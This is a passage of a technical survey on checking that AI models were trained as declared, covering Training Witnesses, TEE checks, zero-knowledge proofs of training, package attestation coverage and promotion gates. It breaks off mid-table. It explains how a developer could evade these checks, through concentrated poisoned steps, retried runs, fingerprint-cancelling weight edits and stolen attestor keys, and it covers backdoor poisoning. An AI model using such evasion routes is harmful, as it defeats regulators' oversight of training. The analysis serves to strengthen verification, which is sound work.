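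Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from Atlas's threat model because much other research addresses them and operators can add further defences. This exclusion fits badly with the rest of the threat model, which includes malicious insiders at the cloud provider, the people most likely to have physical access to the servers.

How much the exclusion of physical attacks matters depends on who needs convincing. A company that rents machines from a large cloud provider rarely has physical access to them, so attestation can give its customers fairly good evidence that the company did not tamper with the machines. A developer that owns its data centre has unlimited time with every chip. If a regulator wants to know whether that developer trained a model as declared, the developer is also the party best placed to carry out a physical attack.

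Fedorkow and colleagues advise owners to protect their equipment physically, because a counterfeit device containing a stolen TPM would look genuine. A regulator could also list the approved chips' identities, seal the servers and inspect them without notice. The list would expose evidence signed by any other chip, but it would not help if the developer had attacked an approved one. A regulator who cannot control access to the hardware would need to check the training computation itself, without relying on trusted GPUs.

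## Training Witnesses: attesting the steps inside a training run

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that checks the training computation itself while the model trains. It writes a signed record of each weight update and repeats a random 1% of the updates to see whether they followed the declared program on the declared data. Liu and Sharma mainly want researchers to be able to trust each other's results without retraining, but a company could show the same record to an auditor.

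Earlier methods of proving which data went into a model were too slow or missed too much. A language model briefly overfits to the examples it has just seen, so statistical methods let an auditor compare saved checkpoints with the declared data. One such method, by Choi and colleagues, is fairly fast, but Liu and Sharma found that it cannot reliably detect undeclared additions, because the model still shows signs of all the declared data. Other methods save frequent checkpoints and repeat the training between some of them, which takes a lot of resources from both the developer and the auditor.

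### The parties and the tape

The trainer is the program that trains the model. The prover runs beside it on the same machine and writes the record, which Liu and Sharma call a tape. The verifier is an outsider who checks the tape and has a copy of the initial weights and optimizer state. If the company used this system, the trainer and prover would run on its own cluster, and the regulator would be the verifier. Liu and Sharma assume the trainer is malicious. It controls the data, memory and storage and may collude with the prover's host program, so the verifier has to trust one component of the prover, the attestor, which holds the signing keys.

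The tape begins with the verifier's unpredictable number, digests of the initial state and the training program, and the first public key. It then lists digests of the prover's software, followed by one record per update. Each record contains the digest of the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder records unnoticed. The attestor signs each record with a new key, derived by hashing the previous key, and then discards the old key. Someone who steals a key could therefore forge later records but not earlier ones.

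For each update, the prover does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the current weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It hashes these entries together with the previous record to draw a number between 0 and 1. If the number is no greater than p, the step gets a replay.
4. For a replay, it restores the old weights and optimizer state, runs the declared program on the same batch and compares the results.
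5. If the trainer releases a checkpoint at this point, the prover adds its digest.

The trainer must commit to a result before it learns whether the prover will check it. The declared program is the compiled code that JAX or PyTorch runs on the accelerator, and new data can enter only through the recorded batch. The prover also measures the program's size, because a program with a dataset hidden inside it would need no batches. But the company can keep the program secret and reveal only its digest. If the program contained a small malicious rule, such as a bonus for insecure code, every replay would apply the same rule and pass.

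### Fingerprinting the weights

Saving all the weights after every step would take petabytes for a large model, so the prover keeps a fingerprint instead. It multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q with far fewer columns and hashes the product θQ. Each row of θQ contains a few weighted sums of the weights in the same row of θ. With one sum per row, changing a single weight would change the sum, but an attacker could change two weights so that the effects cancel. With l sums per row, an attacker has to change at least l + 1 weights in a row to hide the edit.

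The optimizer state needs a different fingerprint because the verifier never has to recompute it from a released file. The prover uses a hash with fresh random numbers at every step and repeats it over T rounds. Two different states produce the same result with probability at most about 2⁻ᵀ.

### How many bad steps escape

Suppose the prover replays each step with probability p, and k steps are invalid. If a replay always exposes an invalid step, all k escape with probability

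(1 − p)ᵏ.

| Share of steps replayed | 1 bad step | 10 bad steps | 50 bad steps | 300 bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% | Below 0.001% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Below 0.001% |

The chance of detection depends on the number of bad steps, not the length of the run. This is a weakness because a few steps may be enough for an attack. The 250 poisoned documents described in section 2, which planted a backdoor, contain roughly 420,000 tokens. Gensyn's OPEN-1B trained on nearly 5 million tokens per step, so all of them would fit into one step. They might work less well that way than scattered through the run, but even if they were spread over 250 different steps, checking 1% of steps would miss all of them about 8% of the time.

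An attacker could also repeat the whole run until the prover happens to miss every bad step. To prevent this, the verifier registers one attempt for each unpredictable number and counts an aborted run as a failure. At p = 1%, an attacker with 300 bad steps would need about 20 runs, and one with a single bad step would usually succeed the first time. Liu and Sharma are therefore mistaken that retrying would be impractical because it would take 100 runs on average. The rule about aborted runs is essential, but it will be awkward to enforce because long training jobs often crash for innocent reasons.

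### The gap in the guarantee

The formula above assumes that every replay of a bad step exposes it, which the system doesn't guarantee. A replay compares the fingerprint of the weights and the full optimizer state, but it checks only one randomly chosen weight directly. If an attacker edits the weights so that the fingerprint stays the same and leaves the optimizer state as an honest step would, only that single weight can give the edit away. In the worst case, the proven limit on one bad step's chance of escaping is

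1 − p × g/N,

where N is the number of weights in the model and g is the smallest number of altered weights that can hide from the fingerprint.

Suppose a model has 2 billion weights and the fingerprint keeps 20 sums per row, so g is 21. With p = 1%, the proof guarantees only about a 1 in 10 billion chance of catching a bad step. Even with 300 such steps, the guaranteed chance of catching at least one is about 3 in 100 million, compared with 95% from the simple formula.

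The simple formula holds if the bad step also changes the optimizer state. Training on an undeclared batch normally changes it, because the optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients. To exploit the gap, an attacker would have to correct the optimizer state afterwards and confine the edit to a few carefully chosen weights. Nobody has shown that such a small edit can plant a backdoor. Having the prover compare all the weights during each replay should close the gap, but Liu and Sharma do not measure how much overhead this would add.

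The fingerprint is more useful between replays. If someone swaps the weights between two steps, the two fingerprints normally won't match, even if the prover replays neither step. The verifier can also compute the fingerprint of the released weights and look for it on the tape, which ties the published model to the recorded run. To link the steps, the proof relies on both the fingerprint and the assumption that the attestor makes each step start from exactly the weights the previous one left in memory.

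### Asking what was in the data

To make the data searchable, the prover also computes a rolling hash of every stretch of L consecutive tokens in each batch. To check whether the company trained on a public benchmark's questions, the regulator tokenizes them, hashes every stretch of L tokens and searches the tape for matches. A match is evidence that the text was in a recorded batch. Showing that a text was absent is harder, because the tape must cover all the data the model saw. The verifier relies on sampled replays to check this, so the sampling limits how certain the answer can be.

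What the verifier can ask depends on how much the company publishes.

| Published | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|
| Weights, data and training procedure | That the run used the declared training data, and that it did not use a given test set |
| Weights and evaluation data | That the run did not use a given test set |
| Access through an API only | Nothing, because there are no weights to match with the tape |

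With open weights alone, the regulator can search for texts it already has, but it cannot list what else was in the training data. The search also finds only exact token sequences, so it would miss a benchmark question that someone paraphrased or translated before training.

The rolling hashes also undermine the privacy that Liu and Sharma promise. Each hash is a sum of token numbers multiplied by falling powers of a constant a, modulo a large prime. Multiplying one hash by a and subtracting the result from the next hash cancels everything except the token that left the stretch and the one that entered it. The vocabulary in their experiments has about 100,000 tokens, so anyone with the tape and the constants could quickly find both tokens by trial and error and recover most of the training text. Unless the implementation protects the hashes further, a company with private data should not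 hand over such a tape.

### Experiments

Liu and Sharma tested the system on GPT-style models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main result, training a 2.02-billion-parameter model split across two H100 GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory, with 1% of steps replayed. Splitting a model suits the system because the prover can copy the optimizer state to main memory while the GPUs exchange data during each step. If the same overhead applied to Olmo 3, it would add about nine days of pre-training, but the performance tests used no more than two GPUs.

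To test detection, the researchers replaced declared sequences with undeclared ones, added sequences, and left some out. Detection rates closely matched the theory and were nearly 100% for the amounts of data that earlier research linked to successful poisoning. However, the researchers spread the changes uniformly over the run, which makes random checks most likely to detect them. An attacker would concentrate the changes in as few steps as possible.

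They also attacked the fingerprint directly by trying to change a 100-million-parameter model's output on chosen 64-token sequences while keeping its other behaviour and its fingerprint the same. In some of these attacks, they restricted the edits to directions that would leave the fingerprint unchanged in exact arithmetic. The system still detected every attack they plotted. Rounding errors probably made the restricted edits detectable, and a more careful attacker might be able to remove those errors.

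### The attestor

In the security proof, the attestor can run in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly. The fast version instead uses an obfuscated program that hides its keys and workings from the machine's owner. Liu and Sharma report overhead figures only for the obfuscated version, so nobody has shown that the system can be both fast and as secure as the security proof assumes.

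If the company extracted the attestor's secrets, it could sign any tape and predict which steps would be replayed. Since the draw depends on the recorded data, the company could keep making small changes to a bad batch until the draw didn't select it. At p = 1%, the first attempt would nearly always work.

The attestor's defences against this are modest. Its helper functions run in the same Python process as the company's own code because they have to handle the company's data structures. The system fingerprints these functions and blocks some risky operations, which Liu and Sharma describe as a best effort. They tested the software by having an AI agent running Kimi K3 attack it for eight hours, and the agent failed to produce a false tape that the verifier would accept. They acknowledge that this was not a professional audit, and a developer with a lot at stake could spend months on the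 same task.

Liu and Sharma intend the zero-knowledge virtual machine for light work such as hashing, while the replay runs on the trainer's own GPU. The proof would therefore show that the hashes are correct, but not that the GPU ran the declared program. Auditors in Gensyn's scheme from section 1 avoid this problem by repeating steps on their own devices, but they need access to the data.

### Sampled recomputation by a TEE

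A TEE could protect the attestor better than obfuscation. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a TEE on an ordinary processor to check that a company training on an untrusted GPU used differential privacy. Their work builds on earlier systems such as TrustFL and GINN. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a model. It caps the gradient (the proposed change to the weights) from each training example and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to cheat.

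The TEE keeps the master copy of the weights, adds the noise and applies every update. The GPU supplies only the combined gradient. Because the weights never leave the TEE's control, it needs no fingerprint to connect one step with the next. After each gradient arrives, the TEE makes a secret random choice to recompute it with probability p. With p = 10%, the chance that 50 clearly false gradients all go undetected is about 0.5%.

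Because of rounding, even an honest GPU's result differs slightly from the TEE's, so the TEE can't require an exact match. But if the TEE accepts small differences, a dishonest GPU can push the model slightly in the same direction at every step, and no individual check will catch it. In Ge and colleagues' design, the TEE therefore adds the difference on each checked step to a running sum and stops the run if the sum exceeds a limit. If a difference is unusually large, the TEE recomputes the gradient at higher precision, and it accepts only a limited number of such cases.

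Because the GPU can't predict which steps will be checked, the sum over the checked steps also limits the total over the whole run. For GPT-2, the limit is equivalent to 9.5 maximum-size gradients, and an attacker has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it and still passing. Ge and colleagues estimate that a slack of 10 such gradients lowers the chance of catching 40 full-strength false gradients from 98.5% to 95.8%. The tolerance has to be set for each combination of GPU, processor and software, so a new GPU model requires new measurements.

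Training Witnesses avoids much of this problem by replaying the same compiled program on the same hardware. Rounding could still cause a mismatch when an outsider fingerprints the released weights on a different machine, because the published algorithm hashes the fingerprint and even a tiny difference would change the hash. The experiments instead allow a relative difference of up to 0.00001.

Checking 10% of steps in the TEE added 4.4–14.9% to the time needed to fine-tune small language models on one GPU. Running everything inside the TEE would have taken 8.0–9.2 times as long as on the GPU. When the TEE checked 15% of steps, it could no longer keep up with the larger models, and the overhead reached 30.2%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 19% for Training Witnesses, because the baseline here is differentially private training, which is slower than ordinary training.

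Ge and colleagues tolerate fewer than 50 false steps because, in their own attacks, 50 false steps improved the model by less than one point on every task except one, where it gained 2.3. This argument is reasonable for a company that wants a more accurate model, but it does not apply to an insider who wants to plant a backdoor and doesn't care about overall accuracy. Ge and colleagues also calculate that an attacker who used the false steps to expose one person's data could, in the worst case, weaken the privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds.

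### The cost of proving everything

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone verify that a stated computation took place without seeing its private inputs. The verifier would not have to trust a chip manufacturer or an obfuscated program. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues) defined what such a proof should guarantee for training and noted that general-purpose proof systems would be far too slow. *zkDL* (2023) then presented what it calls the first such proof for deep learning.

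To prove a training step, the company first commits to the data and weights, much as it would with a digest, then writes the calculation as equations over whole numbers modulo a prime. The verifier can check the large sums in a matrix multiplication with a short series of random challenges. For functions that are hard to write as simple equations, the company proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

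GPUs are designed for low-precision fractions, not for the arithmetic these proofs use, and the proof has to account for every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model requires about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

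The most advanced systems prove low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the base model fixed. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes 122–249 seconds to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving one day of fine-tuning would take almost three years on the same hardware. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 or 31.2 seconds per step, depending on the size of the add-on. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days, but a laptop could check the combined proof in a fraction of a second.

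Some systems reduce the work by proving less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) leaves out the weight updates. The company commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the company proves how the checkpoint performs on them. This takes 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Because the auditor chooses the test after the commitment, the company can't tune the model to it. But the proof doesn't cover the data that produced the checkpoint, so it can't replace a record of the training. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes older systems, such as VeriML, that prove only randomly chosen training steps. As in Training Witnesses, this saves work, but a few bad steps will probably go undetected.

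Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose extending sampled proofs to the pre-training of the largest models. They cite an earlier estimate that proving a full run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Instead, the developer would commit to intermediate results throughout the run and later prove only the steps an auditor selects. They expect this to add about 2–10% to the cost of training, excluding the proofs themselves, mostly because the GPUs must return identical results every time.

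The design also requires an auditor's device on the network cables between the servers. Without it, all the evidence would come from the developer's own machines, so the developer could invent consistent records for a run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems and estimate that a working prototype would take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

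## Package registries: coverage as it has been measured

Package registries are one of the few places where outsiders can measure what share of packages has attestations, because PyPI and npm publish attestations alongside the package files. That share matters for training, since a container image usually includes many packages from these registries.

Many maintainers started attesting without extra work because, according to Sigstore, the standard publishing component for GitHub signed releases by default if a project used trusted publishing. When PyPI announced support for attestations in November 2024, 20 of its 360 most-downloaded packages had them, according to the forum post *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of all uploads over the past year included an attestation.

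*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found attestations on 2.0–6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance on 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of sampled PyPI packages. The results are compatible because the studies counted different things.

### Why the figures differ

Solarin and colleagues listed the packages in npm, PyPI, Crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems (Ruby), and checked whether the latest file of each had an attestation. Registries keep old packages indefinitely, so the denominator includes many packages whose maintainers stopped work before attestations existed.

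Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. In one sample, about half of the popular candidates met this condition, but only 13.7% of the randomly drawn ones did. A package counted as covered if any of its releases had provenance.

| Source | Counted as covered | Out of | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarin and colleagues | Packages whose latest file has an attestation | All packages in each of four registries | 2.0–6.6% |
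| PyPI | Uploads with an attestation | All uploads to PyPI in a year | 17% |
| Santos-Grueiro | Packages with provenance on any release | Random npm packages with at least four releases | 25.9% |
| Santos-Grueiro | Packages with provenance on any release | Popular npm packages with at least four releases | 51.4% |

A rough calculation brings the two studies together. Suppose 13.7% of all packages release often enough to qualify, 25.9% of those have provenance, and no other package does. Coverage of the whole registry would then be

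0.137 × 0.259 ≈ 3.5%,

which lies within the range that Solarin and colleagues found. The estimate is crude, because the 13.7% combines five registries and some packages with few releases do have attestations. But it suggests that the activity requirement alone could account for most of the gap.

Counting a package as covered if any release has provenance or an attestation, rather than only if the latest one does, probably matters much less. Of 188 packages that had ever published a stable release with either, Santos-Grueiro found only 19 that later published a stable release without it. Counting only the latest release would therefore lower coverage in these samples by at most about a tenth.

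The numerator also depends on what counts as an attestation. For some packages, Crates.io publishes a record of the repository, the commit and the run that uploaded the release. Solarin and colleagues count these packages as attested, but Santos-Grueiro notes that the record is not an attestation. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires a signature on every file, and 99% of the sampled packages there had one. These signatures identify only a key, not the repository or the build, but counting them as attestations would make coverage look almost complete.

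Counting releases instead of packages can also distort the result. Three packages accounted for 60–71% of the npm releases in each of the first three samples, so a per-release figure would have mostly reflected those packages. Projects that upload often also have more influence on PyPI's 17%, though the distortion is milder.

The right denominator depends on the purpose. For the company from the earlier sections, it is the set of packages in its own training image. Most of those packages are probably popular and regularly updated, so their coverage is likely closer to 40% than to 4%.

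### Machine-learning packages

Neither study reports a separate figure for machine-learning packages. Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?*, named after the Python standard for attestations, tracks the 360 most-downloaded PyPI packages and marks those whose latest release has an attestation. It groups the rest by why they lack one: some have published nothing since attestations became available, some come from hosts that cannot generate them, and some could have them but don't. A single coverage percentage would not show these differences. A developer can press a maintainer in the last group to start attesting, but needs another kind of evidence for a package that nobody updates any more.

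Some machine-learning projects attest their releases. ONNX, which maintains a common file format for models, publishes attestations and gives users a command that checks a download against the repository onnx/onnx.

### Can outsiders rebuild attested packages?

An attestation should make it easier for an outsider to rebuild a package from its source and confirm that nobody added code. Solarin and colleagues tested this with a program that uses only public information to find the source commit, rebuild the package with the registry's standard commands and compare the result with the published file. The program accepts the rebuild if the bytes or the file contents are identical, or if the only differences are in material that never runs, such as documentation.

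The team took the latest release of 34,005 packages as of May 2026. It sampled attested and unattested packages separately, because a purely random sample would have contained too few attested ones. It left out packages without a link to a public repository (14.7–42.4% of each registry), so the results are probably better than they would be for entire registries.

On npm, the program produced a rebuild for 72.4% of attested packages, and 73.2% of those rebuilds matched. For unattested packages, the figures were 50.9% and 52.9%. Multiplying the two rates gives matching rebuilds for about 53% of attested packages and 27% of unattested ones.

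The large apparent benefit of attestation may partly reflect other ways in which projects that attest their releases are better organised. The researchers therefore ran the attested packages again without their attestations, so the program had to infer the commit from version tags and dates. The first column of results in the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Registry | Unattested packages matched | Advantage of attested packages, ignoring the attestation | Further gain from using the attestation |
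|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 65% | 18.2 points | 0.8 points |
| npm | 27% | 24.5 points | 1.5 points |
| PyPI | 32% | 39.9 points | 3.6 points |
| RubyGems | 56% | 16.5 points | −0.9 points |

Nearly all of the advantage of attested packages comes from the projects that publish them, not from the attestations. Requiring every maintainer to attest would therefore improve a registry much less than a simple comparison of attested and unattested packages suggests.

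Attestations help so little because they usually omit details that a rebuild needs. Solarin and colleagues investigated 134 attested packages whose rebuilds did not match byte for byte, and identified 185 causes. Three kinds made up 61%: different versions of build tools or dependencies, workflow steps that changed the source code, and files generated by the workflow. One package, tidesurf, was built with version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that translates Python code into C. The rebuild fetched version 3.2.6, which produced different C files.

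Sometimes even the commit recorded in the provenance was wrong. Some workflows commit a new version number and publish from that commit, but the provenance records the commit that started the workflow. Training provenance would have the same flaw if a job edited its own configuration after launch and the platform recorded only the original commit.

Python packages with compiled parts matched far less often than those written purely in Python. This matters for machine learning because its numerical libraries rely heavily on compiled code. A mismatch doesn't mean that someone tampered with the package. Solarin and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, since a better rebuilding program might match more packages.

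### pnpm's rule against weaker evidence

Few users would rebuild a package, but an installer can check its attestations automatically. In November 2025, pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, added an optional rule that ranks a release from a trusted publisher above one with only provenance, and provenance above no evidence. With the rule on, pnpm blocks a version if any release of the package published before it, regardless of version number, had stronger evidence.

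The rule targets releases uploaded with a stolen token, like the later Ultralytics versions. Evidence can also drop for an innocent reason, such as a maintainer publishing an urgent fix by hand.

#### What it blocks

Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on 27 September 2026 with pnpm 10.29.3 by requesting the latest version of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and of 997 recently updated ones. The rule blocked 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%). In most cases, the release that triggered the block was a dependency of the requested package.

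One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. semver is a small library for comparing version numbers, with about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023 its maintainers fixed a security flaw in version 7.5.2 and published the fix with provenance. A month later, one of them applied the fix to the older 6.x line for users who had not moved to version 7, and published it by hand without provenance. pnpm compares 6.3.1 with the earlier 7.x releases, so it rejects a genuine security fix as a "possible package takeover".

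Because so many packages depend on semver, users who turn the rule on soon have to make exceptions. Of 4,516 public GitHub repositories that Santos-Grueiro found using the rule, 37.1% exempt at least one release from it, and 994 exempt semver 6.3.1. Exempting one exact version carries little risk if somebody has reviewed that version. But 290 repositories exempt entire packages, which would also let through a malicious release of those packages.

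The rule could instead compare each release only with others on the same major version. In a replay of the test, this blocked as few as 2 popular and 31 recently updated installs. It would also have let in the malicious release axios 0.30.4, because the maintainers had published 0.30.3 by hand from the same account. The two releases had identical evidence, so no rule that ranks evidence could have told them apart.

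pnpm also lets users exempt releases above a certain age. With a limit of one day, none of the popular installs failed, since every release behind those failures was more than 600 days old. But age does not show that a release is safe, and the limit switches off the check for any malicious release that survives longer than a day.

#### Which attacks it catches

The rule can catch an attack only if an earlier release of the package had stronger evidence. Santos-Grueiro examined npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and counted 1,654 established packages that attackers had compromised. Only 289 of them (17.5%) had provenance or a trusted publisher on an earlier release.

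This figure measures coverage among attacked packages, so it is more relevant for judging protection than the 43% figure for sampled npm packages. It is also very uncertain. Two campaigns account for about half of the 289 packages, and without them the share falls to 9.3%. Treating each campaign as one event gives a 95% interval of 6.5% to 43.9%.

Counting malicious versions instead of packages gives 507 of 4,229, or 12.0%. Even this is an upper limit, because npm had deleted the versions and the study assumed they carried no evidence.

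Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 well-documented attacks that used stolen credentials and produced 41 malicious releases in total. The rule, applied to PyPI attestations as well as npm evidence, flagged 17 releases from 5 of the attacks. In the other 7 attacks, the packages had no earlier evidence to compare with.

The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 releases past the rule by adding evidence. For 13 of them, earlier releases had provenance but no trusted publisher. pnpm checks only that provenance exists, so valid provenance from the attacker's own repository would have been enough. The other two were releases of axios, which did have a trusted publisher, but the attacker controlled the maintainer's account and could have registered a different publisher. The attackers had no reason to do this at the time because hardly anyone was checking, but they would probably adapt if many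 more people adopted the rule.

A strict one-day delay before installation would have worked better against these attacks. It would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, whose median time online was about three hours, and the evidence rule would have caught the other five. As more projects adopt attestations, the rule will have more history to compare with, so it will catch more attacks but also block more legitimate releases.

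### Checking against an expectation

Published attestations protect users only if someone checks them against the expected repository and workflow. pnpm's rule doesn't do this, because it checks only what kind of evidence is present.

Santos-Grueiro proposes that registries let each project declare which pipelines may publish its releases and refuse everything else. In the replay, such a policy rejected the same 17 malicious releases as pnpm's rule, and it would also reject provenance from an attacker's own repository. It doesn't solve the backport problem, because all 16 popular installs would still fail until the maintainers published the blocked releases through the declared pipeline. In May 2026, for example, the maintainers of uuid, another npm package, released a security fix again through their trusted publisher, five days after publishing it by hand.

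The expectation also has to be specific enough to catch an attacker without rejecting routine releases. A signing certificate identifies the repository, the workflow file, and the Git branch or tag. Many projects create a new tag for every release, so a checker that required an exact match would raise an alert almost every time. Among packages with at least two signed releases, 75.8% would have triggered at least one such alert. Ignoring the branch and tag lowers this to 13.9%, but the checker then can't distinguish a main branch from an old maintenance branch. Santos-Grueiro suggests checking the repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and checking the branch only where a project signs from maintenance branches.

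Some legitimate changes would still cause alerts. The machine-learning library scikit-learn and the plotting library matplotlib each moved their signing to a separate release repository. A company that had recorded the old repository as the expected one would have had to find out whether the move was genuine before updating its training image.

A second attack on LiteLLM, on 21 October 2026, shows why it helps to check the repository. Since the attack in March, the project had adopted trusted publishing and signed its container images, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. The attacker used stolen credentials to alter the release workflow, which then produced signed but malicious packages. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the build records for the container image listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm, when the real repository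 is BerriAI/litellm. A program that compared the record with the expected name would have rejected the image because of the extra hyphen, which a person could easily miss.

The same check would have passed if the attacker had put the malicious code in the real repository, as happened with keyv. The npm advisories include 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published this way, through the projects' own trusted publishers.

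## Calculating coverage for a training pipeline

Coverage of the package registries ranged from 2% to 51%, depending on what researchers counted. Anyone could list the packages, but there is no public list of an AI developer's training jobs, so the developer has to draw up its own. It also has to choose a standard of evidence, and its coverage figure means little unless it states both the list and the standard. Finally, the developer has to check the attestations at a point where the result can affect a decision, because unchecked attestations don't stop attacks.

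### The promotion gate

Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate, a control that every artifact must pass before it enters a trusted environment such as the training cluster or the production servers. The gate rejects file formats that can run code on loading, verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans packages and model files for malicious code. It can also use signals from tools that watch the artifact run, such as an unexpected network connection. It then allows the artifact, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine, and writes a machine-readable record in every case.

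The gate works with two sets of claims. The six training claims, listed in section 1, cover the artifact's production. Tan and colleagues suggest hashing the hyperparameters and the accelerator details. A gate that receives only the hashes can check for exact expected values, but it can't apply a rule such as a minimum driver version. The six release claims cover safe use:

- the artifact's name, version and digest, and optionally its signer
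- its file format, with unsafe formats ruled out
- whether it contains custom code, such as a loader or converter
- the results of malware scans, with the versions of the scanners
- the results of basic tests, with their digests
- the access it needs to the network, the file system and GPUs

The last claim is useful even if the others are false. If a model is claimed to need no network access, the operator can block that access, and a hidden loader then cannot send data out.

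Tan and colleagues allow for artifacts that lack trustworthy provenance. If the evidence is insufficient, the gate quarantines the artifact and records what is missing. This is more practical than blocking every unsigned artifact, but someone has to review the quarantined ones, and a team in a hurry will ask for exceptions.

### Threat coverage and inventory coverage

Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate against attack scenarios that use a malicious package modelled on an attack on PyTorch, a collection of malicious models from Hugging Face, and checkpoints with planted backdoors. They define coverage as the share of steps in these scenarios at which at least one of the gate's policies fires. Their position paper has no results, so the coverage such a gate would achieve is unknown.

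Suppose an attacker publishes a package under the name of one of the company's internal packages. The image build downloads it, its code runs in a training job and alters a checkpoint, and the release team promotes the checkpoint. If policies fire at the download and the promotion, coverage is two of the five steps, or 40%.

That 40% could be enough, because blocking the download ends the attack. But a gate would score 100% if it fired at all five steps and only logged warnings, without stopping the attack, or if it fired on every artifact. The company therefore also needs to know how many scenarios the gate stopped and how often it fired on harmless artifacts. Tan and colleagues plan to record both, along with how often staff make exceptions.

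This measure can be called threat coverage. Inventory coverage is the share of jobs, machines or artifacts that have attestations meeting a stated standard. The two can differ widely. A company could attest every job and still have no policy that would catch a malicious commit like keyv's. Another company's gate could detect every scenario in the test set while half of the company's jobs bypass it and read their inputs from storage.

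### Four standards of evidence

Inventory coverage depends on what counts as attested. Suppose the company from the earlier sections ran 1,000 jobs last month. The figures are invented.

| Standard | Jobs that meet it | Coverage | Why jobs drop out here |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attestation exists | 900 | 90% | The platform wrote no statement |
| Its signature verifies | 850 | 85% | No signature, an unknown key, or a later edit |
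| It meets policy | 810 | 81% | Wrong repository, builder or input |
| It rests on hardware evidence | 600 | 60% | The machines did not attest their own state |

Each standard includes the ones above it, so the figure can only fall from one standard to the next. The company could truthfully claim 90% or 60% for the same month. The drops also help the company plan, since the 210 jobs that fail at the last standard need different machines, while the 40 that fail at the policy standard may need only a corrected configuration.

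For a job on many servers, hardware evidence should count only if every server supplied it, since one tampered server can affect all the weights.

Checking that evidence satisfies the policy, as well as that its signature is valid, matters a lot against deliberate manipulation, even though the difference looks small in the example. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, built a release gate and tested it with nine kinds of bad evidence. Their full gate accepts a test result only if an authorised party signed it, it belongs to this deployment and the current rules, the digests of all declared inputs match, it is recent enough, and it is a pass. They compared this gate with one that checks little more than the signature.

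| Evidence presented | Signature-only gate | Full gate |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness result for an older dataset | Released | Held |
| Result from a different deployment | Released | Held |
| Result edited from fail to pass after signing | Held | Held |
| Robustness result that the model team signed itself | Released | Held |
| Result past its maximum age | Released | Held |
| Model built under superseded rules | Held | Held |
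| High-risk system submitted as low-risk | Released | Held |
| Required test never run | Held | Held |
| Result that depends on a changed input nobody declared | Released | Released |

A third gate, which released a model whenever all the scheduled checks had passed, held only one of the nine. These scores show which checks a signature can't replace, but they are not detection rates for real attacks, because Mukhopadhyay and Nalla designed the scenarios and the full gate together.

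The last row describes a limit on any policy, since a gate can compare only declared inputs. To find out how often declarations are incomplete, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 714 public pipelines that use DVC, a tool that reruns a stage only if its declared inputs have changed. In 3.3% of 38,083 commits, DVC's rule would have reused an old result even though the stage's code or configuration had changed. A manual check of 40 such cases confirmed 36, and in 14 of those the change had probably altered the output.

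In one case, a one-line change to an evaluation script at the office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois, affected the statistics the office uses to judge whether valuations are fair. The script was not a declared input, so DVC would have kept the old statistics, and a gate would have accepted them. Automatically declaring all imported code cut such errors from 3.3% to 0.4% of commits, while the share of stages that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. The company should do the same before it counts a reused result as meeting policy.

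### Weighting by compute

A count of jobs gives a five-minute test the same weight as a month of pre-training. The obvious correction is to weight each job by its GPU-hours, the number of GPUs it held multiplied by the hours it held them.

On real clusters, counting jobs gives very different shares from counting GPU time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that pre-training made up 0.9% of jobs but 69.5% of GPU time on one cluster, and 3.2% of jobs but 94.0% of GPU time on another. In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) studied an 800-GPU cluster in Japan during a project to develop medical language models. Single-server jobs made up 76.9% of jobs but 1.8% of GPU time.

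The company's 1,000 invented jobs might break down as follows.

| Stage | All jobs | All GPU-hours | Meets policy: jobs | Meets policy: GPU-hours | Hardware evidence: jobs | Hardware evidence: GPU-hours |
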